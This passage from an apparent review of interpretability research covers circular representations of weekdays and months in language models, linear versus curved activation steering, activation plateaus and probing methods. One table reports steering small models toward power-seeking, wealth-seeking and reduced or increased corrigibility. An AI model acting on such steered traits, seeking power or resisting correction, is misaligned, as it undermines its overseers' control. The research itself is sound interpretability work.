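The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to the task. Without them, the model's accuracy is still well above chance, so it must reach some answers in other ways.

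Each neuron computes a product. For an activation x, its strength is

s(g·x) × (u·x),

where g and u are the neuron's two sets of input weights and s is a smooth relative of ReLU. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons mainly read the starting time through one factor and the duration through the other. For one neuron, the first factor is active when the hour is a multiple of five, and the second when the duration is one more than a multiple of five. Adding by rotation requires products of this kind, and Kantamneni and Tegmark had inferred them in GPT-J without finding them.

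The neurons fall into groups, one for each of the six periods. Each neuron in a group adds a vector to the plane for its period, and together these vectors point at roughly the correct angle. For "four hours after 18:00", the period-5 group points to 2, because 22 is two more than a multiple of five. Two neurons track only whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, the model gives more probability to the answers on either side of the correct one.

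So the model does calculate with circles, but their periods suit decimal numbers rather than the calendar. With a circle of period 12, it would not have needed a separate step to convert 14 to February.

### The evidence from wrong answers

The model's mistakes also seem to be evidence against rotation. It correctly answered every months question with a sum of 12 or less, but only 55% of those with larger sums. Larger sums require an extra conversion in base 10, whereas moving past December on a circle is the same as any other step.

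This argument is weaker than it looks. Llama 3 8B, the previous version of the model, missed only one of Engels and colleagues' questions about months, although the answer lies past December in 78 of them. Engels and colleagues used different wording and shorter durations, and considered only which month scored highest, so the two tests aren't directly comparable. But Feucht and colleagues also found that changing the wording of the months questions, with durations of up to a year, reduced accuracy from 81% to 51% with one alternative and 19% with another.

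### Whether both findings can be true

Engels and colleagues described the circles they edited as the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. The two studies seem to contradict each other, but they examined different tokens. The circle edit changed the token for the day or month, and worked only before the models copy that information to the last token. The addition comes later. In Llama-3.1-8B, the order is roughly this:

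| Token | Layers | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Starting month | up to about 17 | a circle of twelve months |
| Last token | 15 to 18 | the duration arrives, then the starting month |
| Last token | 18 | the sum, on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 |
| Last token | 22 to 25 | a circle for the answer |

Both results can therefore be true. If the model reads the month from the circle, moving the point from August to October changes the sum from 14 to 16 and the answer from February to April. The edit would work just as well if later layers used the circle only to look up the month's number (8 for August).

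The model must compute the decimal features from the circle of months. No linear function of a twelve-month circle repeats every ten months, so this requires a non-linear step before layer 18. That step may happen in the MLPs at the month's token, but neither study traced it.

This fits the statistical account well, since text statistics would put the months on a circle whatever the task. Later layers could read the month from the circle because the information is there, so a circle can have a statistical origin and still affect the answer.

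The circle in layers 22 to 25 is harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues located the computation of the answer at the last token in about layers 20 to 25, which would match the stage at which Llama converts 14 to February. The model may use a circle for that conversion, since 14 and 2 fall at the same point on a twelve-month circle. The circle could also appear only after the conversion, as the way the model stores any month. Feucht and colleagues didn't study this step. They also tested only one model and only questions that count forwards, so rotation around the calendar might still occur in other models or for questions such as "What month is four months before July?"

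## Whether steering should follow the curve

If a model's answers depend on where an activation lies along a curve, linear steering moves the activation in a straight line between two points on the curve, while manifold steering follows the curve itself. Both can start and finish at the same points, so they differ only in how the model behaves in between.

### What a straight line does on a circle

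This example moves in a straight line from one day to another on an idealised circle of weekdays with radius 1. The figures are this reference's own calculations.

| Days apart | Distance from the centre at the halfway point | Length of the arc relative to the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% of the radius | 1.03 |
| 2 | 62% | 1.15 |
| 3 | 22% | 1.38 |

If distance from the centre represents intensity, then halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, the day is represented at less than a quarter of its usual strength. The angle also changes unevenly along the line, by 12° in the first quarter and 131° in the middle half. As a result, Tuesday or Wednesday is the nearest day for only 29% of the line, compared with 67% of the arc.

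If the days lie on a flat circle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes Tuesday and Wednesday in the right order. If the curve instead bends through six dimensions so that all seven days are equally far apart, the line doesn't pass near either of them. Its midpoint is 0.76 from Monday and Thursday and 1.32 from every other day, so a model that picks the nearest day would jump from Monday to Thursday.

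Following the curve matters when steering stops partway, either to produce a value in between or because the right steering strength is unknown. It doesn't matter when the aim is to make the model say "Thursday" instead of "Monday" and the steering can move the activation all the way to "Thursday".

### One curve for the activations, another for the answers

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked the model questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages, such as "What is four letters after m?", and worked with its activations at layer 28 of 32.

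To fit the curve, they reduced the activations to 64 principal components and averaged those with the same correct answer into a centroid. "Two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" count towards the same centroid. They then drew a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the centroids in their known order. The spline is a closed loop for days and months and an open curve for letters and ages.

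They fitted a second curve to the model's output. For each answer, they averaged the probabilities that the model gave to every possible answer, with one extra entry for all other tokens. They measured the distance between two such lists, p and q, with the Hellinger distance,

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2.

Probabilities add up to 1, so the vector of their square roots has length 1. Each output is then a point on a sphere, and an ordinary spline can pass through the points. For weekdays this curve is also a loop, because the model gives most of the leftover probability to the days next to its answer.

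Distances along the two curves match closely. The table shows how well two measures of distance between activations correlate with distance along the output curve.

| | Along the activation curve | In a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The high correlations are partly a result of the method. Both curves pass through the answers in the same order, which the researchers supplied, and distance along an open curve always grows with the number of answers passed. If the answers were evenly spaced along both curves, the distances would correlate almost perfectly whatever the curves' shapes, so the steering experiments are better evidence.

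### Teleportation

For every pair of answers, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one centroid to the other in 50 steps. If h₀ and h₁ are the centroids, linear steering uses the points

(1 − t)h₀ + t h₁,

where t goes from 0 to 1. Manifold steering interpolates the position along the curve instead. If s(u) is the point on the spline at position u, it uses

s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁).

Following the curve from Monday to Thursday shifted the probability to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On the straight path, probability jumped between non-adjacent answers, an effect the researchers call "teleportation". Near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any single answer.

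To measure how natural each path was, they took the model's output p at each step, found the nearest point q on the output curve, and added up

−log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ),

which is zero when p and q are the same.

| | Manifold steering | Linear steering |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Manifold steering scored about 2.8 times lower on average, but it has a built-in advantage. Its path runs through the centroids for the intermediate answers, and the outputs for those same answers define the output curve. The scores therefore confirm that the curved path visits the intermediate answers, but not that it is a better way to reach the last one. The smoothness may also depend on the layer, since Gupta and colleagues found that steering around the weekday circle at layer 2 changes the output in steps.

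The reverse test avoids part of this problem. Wurgaft and colleagues started from a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The search didn't use the activation curve, but the path it found was usually close to it. For weekdays, the manifold-steering path fit the result with an R² of 0.77, against 0.42 for a straight line. The corresponding values were 0.75 and 0.32 for months, 0.78 and 0.23 for letters, and 0.47 and 0.24 for ages. The search was confined to the first 32 principal components, so it couldn't have found a very different route outside them.

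### A grid of words and a car on a hill

Curves can also form for structures that first appear in the prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues placed unrelated words on a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long random walk between neighbouring words. The average activations for the grid positions formed a curved sheet. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the row and hardly affected the column, and moving along the other did the opposite. Linear steering again jumped between the endpoints.

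They also trained a small recurrent network to predict the next video frame of a car in a valley. The network's 64-dimensional activations trace a curve that folds back on itself, so the car's positions at the left wall and at the goal on the right lie close together. Distance along this curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distance along the output curve, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distance. But the researchers calculated the output probabilities from the activation's distance to each position's centroid, so the two curves were bound to be related. The predicted frames are more convincing evidence. The car moved smoothly up the hill when steering followed the curve, but it blurred and then appeared at the other end when steering followed the straight line.

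### Quantities that vary continuously

A path's intermediate points matter most when every value between its endpoints has a meaning. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 lay along a curve.

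The researchers then tried to move the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500. Going halfway along the straight line from 300 to 700 gave the right mean but a much larger variance. Following a spline gave the right mean and kept the standard deviation close to 100.

Steering along a straight line need not inflate the variance. Averaging the logarithms of two bell curves with the same standard deviation gives the logarithm of a third, with that same standard deviation and a mean halfway between theirs. The steering took place in the last layer, where the scores for the next number are a linear function of the activation, apart from a rescaling. If those scores had matched the logarithm of a bell curve exactly, the straight path should have kept the variance from inflating. The inflation therefore reflects how this model approximates the distribution, and other models may behave differently.

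The model also produces wide distributions without steering. When the numbers in the prompt switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's estimate of the mean moved quickly, but its variance rose and took about 300 more numbers to settle. Steering along the straight path is a poor way to change the mean alone, but high variance is also the model's normal response to conflicting evidence.

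Sarfati and colleagues also steered with linear probes, one for each mean. Adding the difference between the probes for 700 and 300 again changed the shape of the distribution. Turning gradually from each probe to the next preserved the standard deviation, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

A linear probe can thus read a quantity correctly even when its vector is a poor direction for changing that quantity. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) makes the same point about simple pairs such as "dog" and "cat". A probe's vector measures activations, and adding it to them as a displacement is justified only if the geometry is Euclidean. The paper's "dual steering" keeps the linear probe but adds its vector in a second set of coordinates, linked to the model's output distribution. The paper shows that this disturbs other concepts as little as possible.

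Intermediate values can be seen in images. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) generated pictures at five levels of an attribute, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, starting from the same random noise each time. The activations for the middle levels lay off the line between the extremes. As linear steering got stronger, the picture kept its original attribute and then switched to the target. Steering along a learned curve changed the attribute gradually and produced more realistic pictures. It scored 28.6 on a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, compared with 47.9 for linear steering (lower is better).

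### Curveball steering

Most behaviour that people want to steer doesn't come with a list of ordered values. For a trait such as power-seeking, researchers usually have only examples with the trait and examples without it. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, find a curved path from these two groups alone, in four steps:

1. Expand each activation with products of its coordinates, up to degree 2 or 3, and find the main directions of variation in the expanded space. A polynomial kernel, k(x, y) = (x·y + γ)ᵖ, makes this possible without calculating every product.
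2. Average each group in this space and take the direction from one average to the other.
3. Move the current activation along that direction.
4. Convert the result back into an ordinary activation, approximately, and restore whatever part of the original the main directions had left out.

A straight path in the expanded space is generally curved in the original space. With p = 1, the method reduces to a form of linear steering.

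Raval and colleagues first tested Curveball on artificial data, with two groups of points on patches of a sphere in 512 dimensions. They set the curvature κ by giving the sphere a radius of 10/κ. Below a curvature of 2, Curveball and linear steering performed similarly. Above about 8, linear steering pushed points far off the sphere, while Curveball stayed much closer to it. Across all combinations of curvature and steering strength, Curveball came about as close to the target group as linear steering did, or closer, in 72.9% of cases.

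A higher curvature here means a smaller sphere, so a step of the same length is larger relative to the sphere. Linear steering may therefore fail at high curvature partly because it overshoots. This agrees with the calculation for weekdays, where following a straight line does little harm over short distances.

The results for real models are mixed. The first four rows show the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that matches the behaviour. The other rows show the increase in a score out of 100 assigned by another language model.

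| | Phi-3.5-mini, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B, linear | Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
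| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |

Curveball was stronger in ten of the sixteen comparisons and linear steering in five. In Llama, each method was stronger in four, and linear steering was more than three times as effective for rudeness. Raval and colleagues suggest that the traits differ in geometry. They also found that Curveball's step size varies with the activation. For three of the behaviours where Curveball did better in Llama, it tended to take larger steps when the target was further away, but for corrigibility it tended to take smaller ones. This pattern could help predict which method will work, though the correlation was too weak to help much for humour and rudeness.

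### Steering without labels

Fitting a spline requires the correct answer for every prompt, the order of the answers, and a decision about whether they form a loop. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, replace all three with the model's output probabilities and a list of the possible answers, such as the seven weekdays.

They train a small network, the encoder, so that the distance between two encoded activations matches the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs. The encoder then defines a new measure of length. A small step Δ from the activation h has the length

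√(‖J(h)Δ‖² + ε‖Δ‖²),

where J(h)Δ is the resulting movement of the encoded point and ε is a small constant. A step that hardly changes the answer is therefore very short. The steering path is the shortest path under this measure, which is what "Riemannian" refers to. If every direction counted equally, the shortest path would be a straight line, so linear steering is again a special case.

Oozeer and colleagues repeated the four tasks of Wurgaft and colleagues with the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Lower scores again mean outputs closer to natural ones.

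| | Linear | Spline | Label-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

The label-free method did best for days and months and worst for letters and ages. The spline was hardly better than a straight line on any task, contrary to the original study. But in this version of the weekday task, a weekday was the model's most likely next token at only 4% to 5% of the points along either path. Neither method was steering the model properly, so the comparison is weak evidence about which path is better.

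The label-free method also had an advantage unrelated to the shape of its path. It replaced all 4,096 dimensions of the activation, while the other two methods replaced only 64 principal components. When Oozeer and colleagues restricted their own method to 64 components, it did no better than linear steering. Steering along a straight line in all 4,096 dimensions would show how much of the gain comes from the curve, but they left that test for later work.

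### When a straight line is good enough

Linear steering needs two averages and a subtraction. The alternatives need more data and computation. Raval and colleagues generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations per trait, compared with 200 to 300 in earlier datasets. Curveball converts the activation back and forth for every token it steers. The label-free method takes about 30 seconds on a GPU to find one path. Modell's Manifold Probe can also supply a curve for steering, but it needs labelled values.

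Steering along the curve is worth the extra work only where the path bends. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, steered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters between personas, such as a conflict-averse pediatrician and a character from a novel. For the quarter of pairs with the most curved paths, curved steering made the replies at intermediate points more consistent with one another, scoring 0.72 against 0.58 for straight steering in Llama. For the quarter with the straightest paths, the two methods performed about equally. Xu and colleagues recommend curved steering when the distance along the surface is more than 1.2 times the straight-line distance, as it is for about 60% of random pairs. By that rule, only weekdays three apart would qualify, although the comparison is rough because the distance measure in *PersonaManifold* also gives more weight to unusual directions.

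Steering along a few straight segments may capture most of the benefit of following the curve. A straight line between neighbouring weekdays stays at least 90% of the radius from the centre, so going from Monday to Thursday by way of Tuesday and Wednesday stays near the circle. Xu and colleagues tested a similar path made of straight segments between personas. In Llama it scored 0.67, nearly two thirds of the way from the linear steering score to the curved one, and in Mistral it matched the curved path at 0.66.

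For some concepts, a single direction predicts the effects of steering well. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared 14 steering directions for concepts such as truthfulness. It predicted the effect of each one using only how far it pushes the activation along the difference between the two group averages. These predictions had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the measured effects in all six combinations of concept and model. *MetaSteer* (2026) found that the paths activations take under steering are closer to linear for some concepts than for others.

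Wurgaft and colleagues chose tasks in which the answer is a value of the concept and the values have a known order. They haven't tested manifold steering on refusal or sycophancy, which have no agreed list of intermediate values. With only two centroids, one for refusing and one for complying, their spline would be a straight line.

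## Whether the points between known values mean anything

A curve fitted through the seven weekday centroids also passes through stretches where nobody has observed an activation. Steering along the curve moves the activation through these stretches, and treating the angle as a continuous coordinate assumes that all points in them represent something, such as late on Monday. If they do, Olah thinks that continuity would favour counting the weekdays as one feature rather than seven.

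Gupta and colleagues set two conditions for continuity. Ordinary inputs must produce activations between those for the known values, and these intermediate activations must affect the model's behaviour as intermediate values should.

### The evidence for a continuous circle

In most of their plots, Engels and colleagues found no points between neighbouring days. To test whether points could fall there, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the layer-30 activations onto the plane of the weekday circle. As expected, the "very early" points lay closer to the previous day and the "very late" points closer to the next one. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects. The plots don't show whether the model uses these shifts or whether words unrelated to time would cause similar ones.

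The other evidence comes from Wurgaft and colleagues, who steered along the curve at layer 28 and saw the output change smoothly from one day of the week to the next. However, an output split evenly between Monday and Tuesday may just be a mixture of two answers.

Models can also respond smoothly to inputs that mean nothing. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) mixed the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" in varying proportions and inserted the mixtures into questions. As the share of bananas grew, Llama 3's answer to whether the fruit is red changed smoothly from yes to no. For mixtures near the middle, it gave green as the most common colour. Marro and colleagues conclude that models assign meanings to points between words. A simpler explanation is that green is a plausible colour for both fruits, so it becomes the most likely answer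 when the mixture favours neither red nor yellow strongly.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) would count such a point as significant if, for example, it systematically changed the output, even if no human concept matched it. The apple–banana mixtures may pass that test. The claim about weekdays is more specific, because it includes which values the points in between should represent.

### Activation plateaus

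Gupta and colleagues' first experiment relies on an earlier finding. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, described "activation plateaus" in GPT-2, regions around real activations where a small change hardly affects the output. They suggested that the model may be correcting errors by suppressing noise. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that these regions have sharp boundaries and become more distinct as training progresses and model size increases.

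Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, studied how plateaus form in GPT-2 Large. They took two texts that differed only in the last token and moved that token's activation gradually from one version to the other. If A and B are the outputs for the two texts and x is the output at some step, its relative position is

‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖).

The measured value rose steadily for some pairs of texts, but for others it stayed near 0, jumped, and then stayed near 1. The jump was sharper when more layers lay between the change and the measurement. Holding the MLP outputs fixed removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference.

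A toy calculation shows how several weak effects can add up to a jump. Let t be the position between Monday (0) and Tuesday (1), and suppose that each layer replaces t with 3t² − 2t³, which pushes it slightly towards the nearer end. A starting value of 0.3 becomes 0.22 after one layer and 0.005 after four. One layer barely distorts the path, but four move most of its points close to either Monday or Tuesday.

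Plateaus may also help distinguish natural activations from artificial ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that artificial activations built from sparse autoencoder entries lack the plateaus that surround real ones. We would therefore expect low sensitivity all the way around the weekday circle if it is continuous, but only near the days if it consists of seven separate states.

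### Seven minima around the circle

Like Wurgaft and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues fitted a closed spline to the weekday centroids, but they steered much earlier in the model. In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", they changed the weekday token's activation at layer 2 and measured the effect at the final full stop. As they moved around the curve in equal steps, the output and the layer-28 activation changed little near each weekday centroid and quickly in between.

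They also measured sensitivity directly. If x is the activation at layer 2 and y the resulting activation at layer 28, the Jacobian J lists how fast each coordinate of y changes with each coordinate of x. Its overall size,

‖J‖ = √( Σᵢⱼ (∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ)² ),

had seven minima in Llama-3.1-8B, one at each day. The regions of low sensitivity also continued inwards and outwards from the circle, like the spokes of a wheel.

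The size of the effect depends heavily on the direction of the change. The table shows how many times more sensitive the models were at points between the days than at the days themselves.

| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the circle | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction outside the circle's space | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
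| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The large numbers in the first row show that later layers sort positions on the circle into days. The other rows test more directly whether the points in between are unnatural inputs for the model, and they show a modest difference in Llama and none in GPT-2 XL.

The seven steps could come from the weekday names competing to be the next token, although in these sentences the names receive only about 2% of the probability. Removing the names from the output made the pattern much weaker, but seven peaks remained.

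### Why the layer matters

Gupta and colleagues repeated the test on Wurgaft and colleagues' own questions, such as "What day is two days after Monday?" Steering the word "Monday" at layer 2 again produced steps, while steering the answer position at layer 28 produced a smooth change. Llama has 32 layers, so a change at layer 28 passes through only a few more before the model computes its output probabilities. A change at layer 2 passes through almost the whole model, so many more layers can push it towards the nearest day.

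This comparison changes the token as well as the layer. At the answer position, the activation represents the answer rather than the starting day, and steering there has no effect before about layer 18. But Gupta and colleagues also kept the steering at layer 2 and measured the response at every later layer. The contrast between the days and the gaps between them grew from layer to layer, as the work on plateaus predicts.

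A smooth response to steering at a late layer is therefore poor evidence that the model represents values between the days. A stepped response to steering at an early layer doesn't show that it lacks them, because a model could represent "late on Monday" and still round it to Monday when a task needs only the day. The remaining experiments looked for inputs that fall between the days.

### Clock times

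A point between two days might most obviously represent a time of day. Gupta and colleagues filled in the sentence "It was [time] on [day]" with each of the seven days and 22 clock hours, and recorded the activation at the weekday. Early times moved the activation towards the previous day and late times moved it towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found.

These shifts were at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If the angle represented the time of day, with noon at the centre of each day, a time close to midnight should have moved the activation by about 26°. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similarly small shifts.

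The model does represent the time at this token, but almost entirely outside the plane of the weekday circle. The activations varied most along a direction that followed the clock time and was at 88° to that plane.

To test whether the model uses the small shift on the circle, they asked it to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour it predicted. Moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed that average by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They also tried a step of the same length along the direction that separates early from late times, with the part along the circle removed. This made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier when they stepped one way and 1.1 hours later when they stepped the other. A random step of that length had almost no effect. The tiny change from moving along the circle is the strongest evidence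 against reading the angle as a time, because the same method worked in another direction.

### Uncertainty between two days

A point between Monday and Tuesday could also mean "Monday or Tuesday". Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences expressing five levels of preference between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and recorded the activation at the final full stop.

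As the sentence favoured one of the two days less strongly, the activations moved towards the centre of the circle rather than around it. When both days were equally likely, the activations' distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than when the sentence left no doubt about the day. For days two apart, it fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius, while the angle stayed about as close to one of the two days as before. Once the sentence favoured the other day, most activations lay on the line from the centre to that day. An average of the activations near each day would have fallen between the days, where few individual activations were.

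This fits the idea that distance from the centre represents intensity. Uncertainty between two days would also be awkward to represent along the circle, since the point halfway between Monday and Wednesday is Tuesday. Only neighbouring days avoid this problem, and the evidence for them is weaker because, in five additional sets of wordings, the two groups were too close together to separate cleanly.

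### Weekdays in ordinary text

Times and uncertainty are only two guesses about what the gaps might contain. To search more broadly, the researchers took 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used a third of the excerpts to find the circle's plane and analysed the rest.

At first, activations seemed to fill the gaps between days. Activations for the same day were typically 0.65 of the circle's radius from their average, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart. The researchers then made seven versions of each excerpt, one for each day, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. The typical distance fell to 0.23, leaving seven distinct clusters. Most of the scatter had come from differences in context that shifted all seven days together.

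The subtraction wouldn't have hidden movement around the circle. If a context moved every day forward by the same angle, the seven points would rotate about their centre and their average would stay in place, so the rotation would still be visible. The researchers found little of it. The excerpts do leave out one common way of giving a time, as in "Monday night", because "night" comes after the weekday and can't affect the activation at "Monday".

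### How far the result goes

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays are seven states arranged in a circle. Their result is compatible with the evidence that later layers read the day from the circle, but it counts against treating every angle on it as a value.

They studied only weekdays, which are naturally separate values and so may be unusually likely to form clusters. They also acknowledge that nobody fully understands what causes plateaus or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. The high sensitivity between days might partly result from the spline they chose, which could miss the path that natural intermediate activations would take. The clock-time and natural-text experiments depend less on these assumptions than the sensitivity measurements do.

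### Belief states, where the points in between are real

In some networks, theory predicts what the intermediate points mean, and ordinary inputs produce them. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on symbols from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and produce a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols and must infer how likely each state is.

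One of their examples is a sequence that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Suppose an observer who doesn't know the current position in the pattern sees a 0. The fixed 0 is twice as likely to have produced it as the random bit, so there is a two-thirds chance that the fixed 1 comes next and a one-third chance that the fixed 0 does. If the three hidden states, one for each position in the pattern, are the corners of a triangle, this belief is a point on one edge, two thirds of the way from the fixed-0 corner to the fixed-1 corner.

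In general, if η is the list of probabilities for the hidden states, seeing the symbol x changes it to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while producing x. The 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

For Mess3, a process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the transformer's 64-dimensional final activations to these beliefs, and the same fractal appeared. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the pattern collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

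The points inside the triangle are meaningful because each corresponds to particular probabilities and real sequences lead there. The transformer's representations also hold more information than its prediction of the next symbol. In another process, several beliefs give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols. Distances between the representations, combined across all layers, matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of 0.31.

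A regression can't show that the transformer uses these points, so this evidence meets the first of Gupta and colleagues' conditions more clearly than the second. The meaning of a point also depends on the layer. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that activations partway through a transformer trained on Mess3 form a fractal that doesn't match the beliefs.

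Llama-3.2-1B's estimates of an average are a similar case in a language model. Sarfati and colleagues could produce any average they wanted by changing the numbers in the prompt, so they could check the points in between. For example, they could estimate the linear probe for an average of 350 from the probes for 300 and 400. They do not expect this to work for unrelated categories such as cats, dogs and horses.

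### What would settle it for colour and temperature

Colour and temperature vary continuously, so researchers can use real values to test the points between known ones. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested 100 evenly spaced hues and found that their representations formed a closed curve, with the greens bunched together. Ordinary inputs can therefore produce representations at many points around the curve, but this doesn't show whether later layers distinguish between them or treat all greens alike.

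*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) looked for a gap between "cold" and "hot" in six language models, using temperatures from −20 to 100 °C. Adding a boundary at about 22 °C made a continuous description fit worse in all six. The same method found breaks in plain numbers at 10 and 100, where the number of digits changes. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as large as a typical step nearby. A gap between 9 °C and 10 °C might therefore come from the digits rather than the temperature.

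A decisive test would leave some values out when fitting the curve. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) trained a separate steering vector for every whole degree from −20 to 110 °C in a version of Gemma 2 2B, so this would be easy to try. Researchers could fit a curve to the vectors for every tenth degree and check whether it predicts the vector for 37 °C. They would also need to check whether ordinary sentences about 37 °C produce activations near the predicted point, after removing shifts due to context as Gupta and colleagues did.

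They could then steer to the predicted point at an early layer and ask a question whose answer changes gradually with temperature, such as how long an ice cube would take to melt. If the curve is continuous, the answer should match the one the model gives when the prompt states 37 °C. If the model has a few separate states, the answer should stay almost constant over a range of temperatures and then jump. Asking whether water is frozen would work poorly, because the answer should jump at 0 °C even if the model represents temperature continuously. For colour, they could leave out hues between "blue" and "green" and ask how similar the steered colour is to each.

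## Finding curved features with labelled data

To fit a curve for temperature, a researcher needs activations from many sentences and the temperature each sentence mentions. Let x be an activation and z its label, the value of the concept. Methods for finding a curve from these pairs differ mainly in how much the researcher has to decide in advance.

### Averages and principal components

The simplest method averages the activations for each value of the concept and runs PCA on the averages. Averaging mostly cancels out content unrelated to the concept. If this content contributes ten times as much variance as the concept does, averaging 100 sentences per value reduces its contribution to a tenth of the concept's.

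Gurnee and colleagues removed every line break from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. This put the same words at many different character counts, so that differences in content would average out. PCA on the 150 averages, one per character count, gave the six-dimensional curve described earlier.

Averaging doesn't cancel out other content that changes with the value. In ordinary text, −10 °C tends to come with snow and 30 °C with beaches, so the averages would reflect the seasons as well as the temperature. Averages can also fall where there are few real activations, as Gupta and colleagues found for sentences that left open which of two days was meant. The method also needs several examples of each value, which is a problem for quantities such as exact release dates.

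### One classifier per interval

When each value has few examples, a researcher can divide the range into intervals and train a linear classifier for each one. *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum, Allen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a general version called linear field probing, which replaces an ordinary probe's single weight vector with one for every value of the concept. These weight vectors trace their own curve, and Yocum and colleagues prove that its shape determines which functions of the concept a linear map can read.

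Sarfati and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.2-1B's estimate of the mean of a list of numbers. They used nine means, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. For an activation x, the classifier computes a score wᵢ·x for each mean i and predicts the mean with the highest score. Its accuracy on new activations rose from 0.87 in the first layer to 0.99 in the last. The weight vectors for neighbouring means were similar, and the similarity fell smoothly as the difference between the means increased.

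A classifier trained to separate a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 also worked on nearby pairs of means, but not on distant ones. Sarfati and colleagues see this as a sign of curvature. But if the classifier kept its original threshold, it would fail on distant pairs even if the means lay along a straight line, because 600 and 650 would both fall on the 350 side.

They also warn that the weight vectors can have a different shape from the activations. Suppose the values 1 to 9 lie along a straight line, and an activation is at position t. To pick the nearest value, a classifier can give each value i the score

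i·t − i²/2.

The second part doesn't depend on the activation, so it would normally go into the classifier's constant, b. Sarfati and colleagues left out the constant, so the classifier has to get the second part from a direction along which all the activations have the same coordinate. The weight vectors then lie on a parabola even though the activations lie on a line, because their coordinates along the line and this other direction are proportional to (i, −i²/2). The averages are therefore more reliable evidence of the representation's shape.

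Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 classifiers, one per character count. Six dimensions captured 82% of the variance among the classifiers' weight vectors, compared with 95% for the averages. Each classifier responded most strongly around its own count and faintly at some counts further away, as one would expect from the ringing in the curve.

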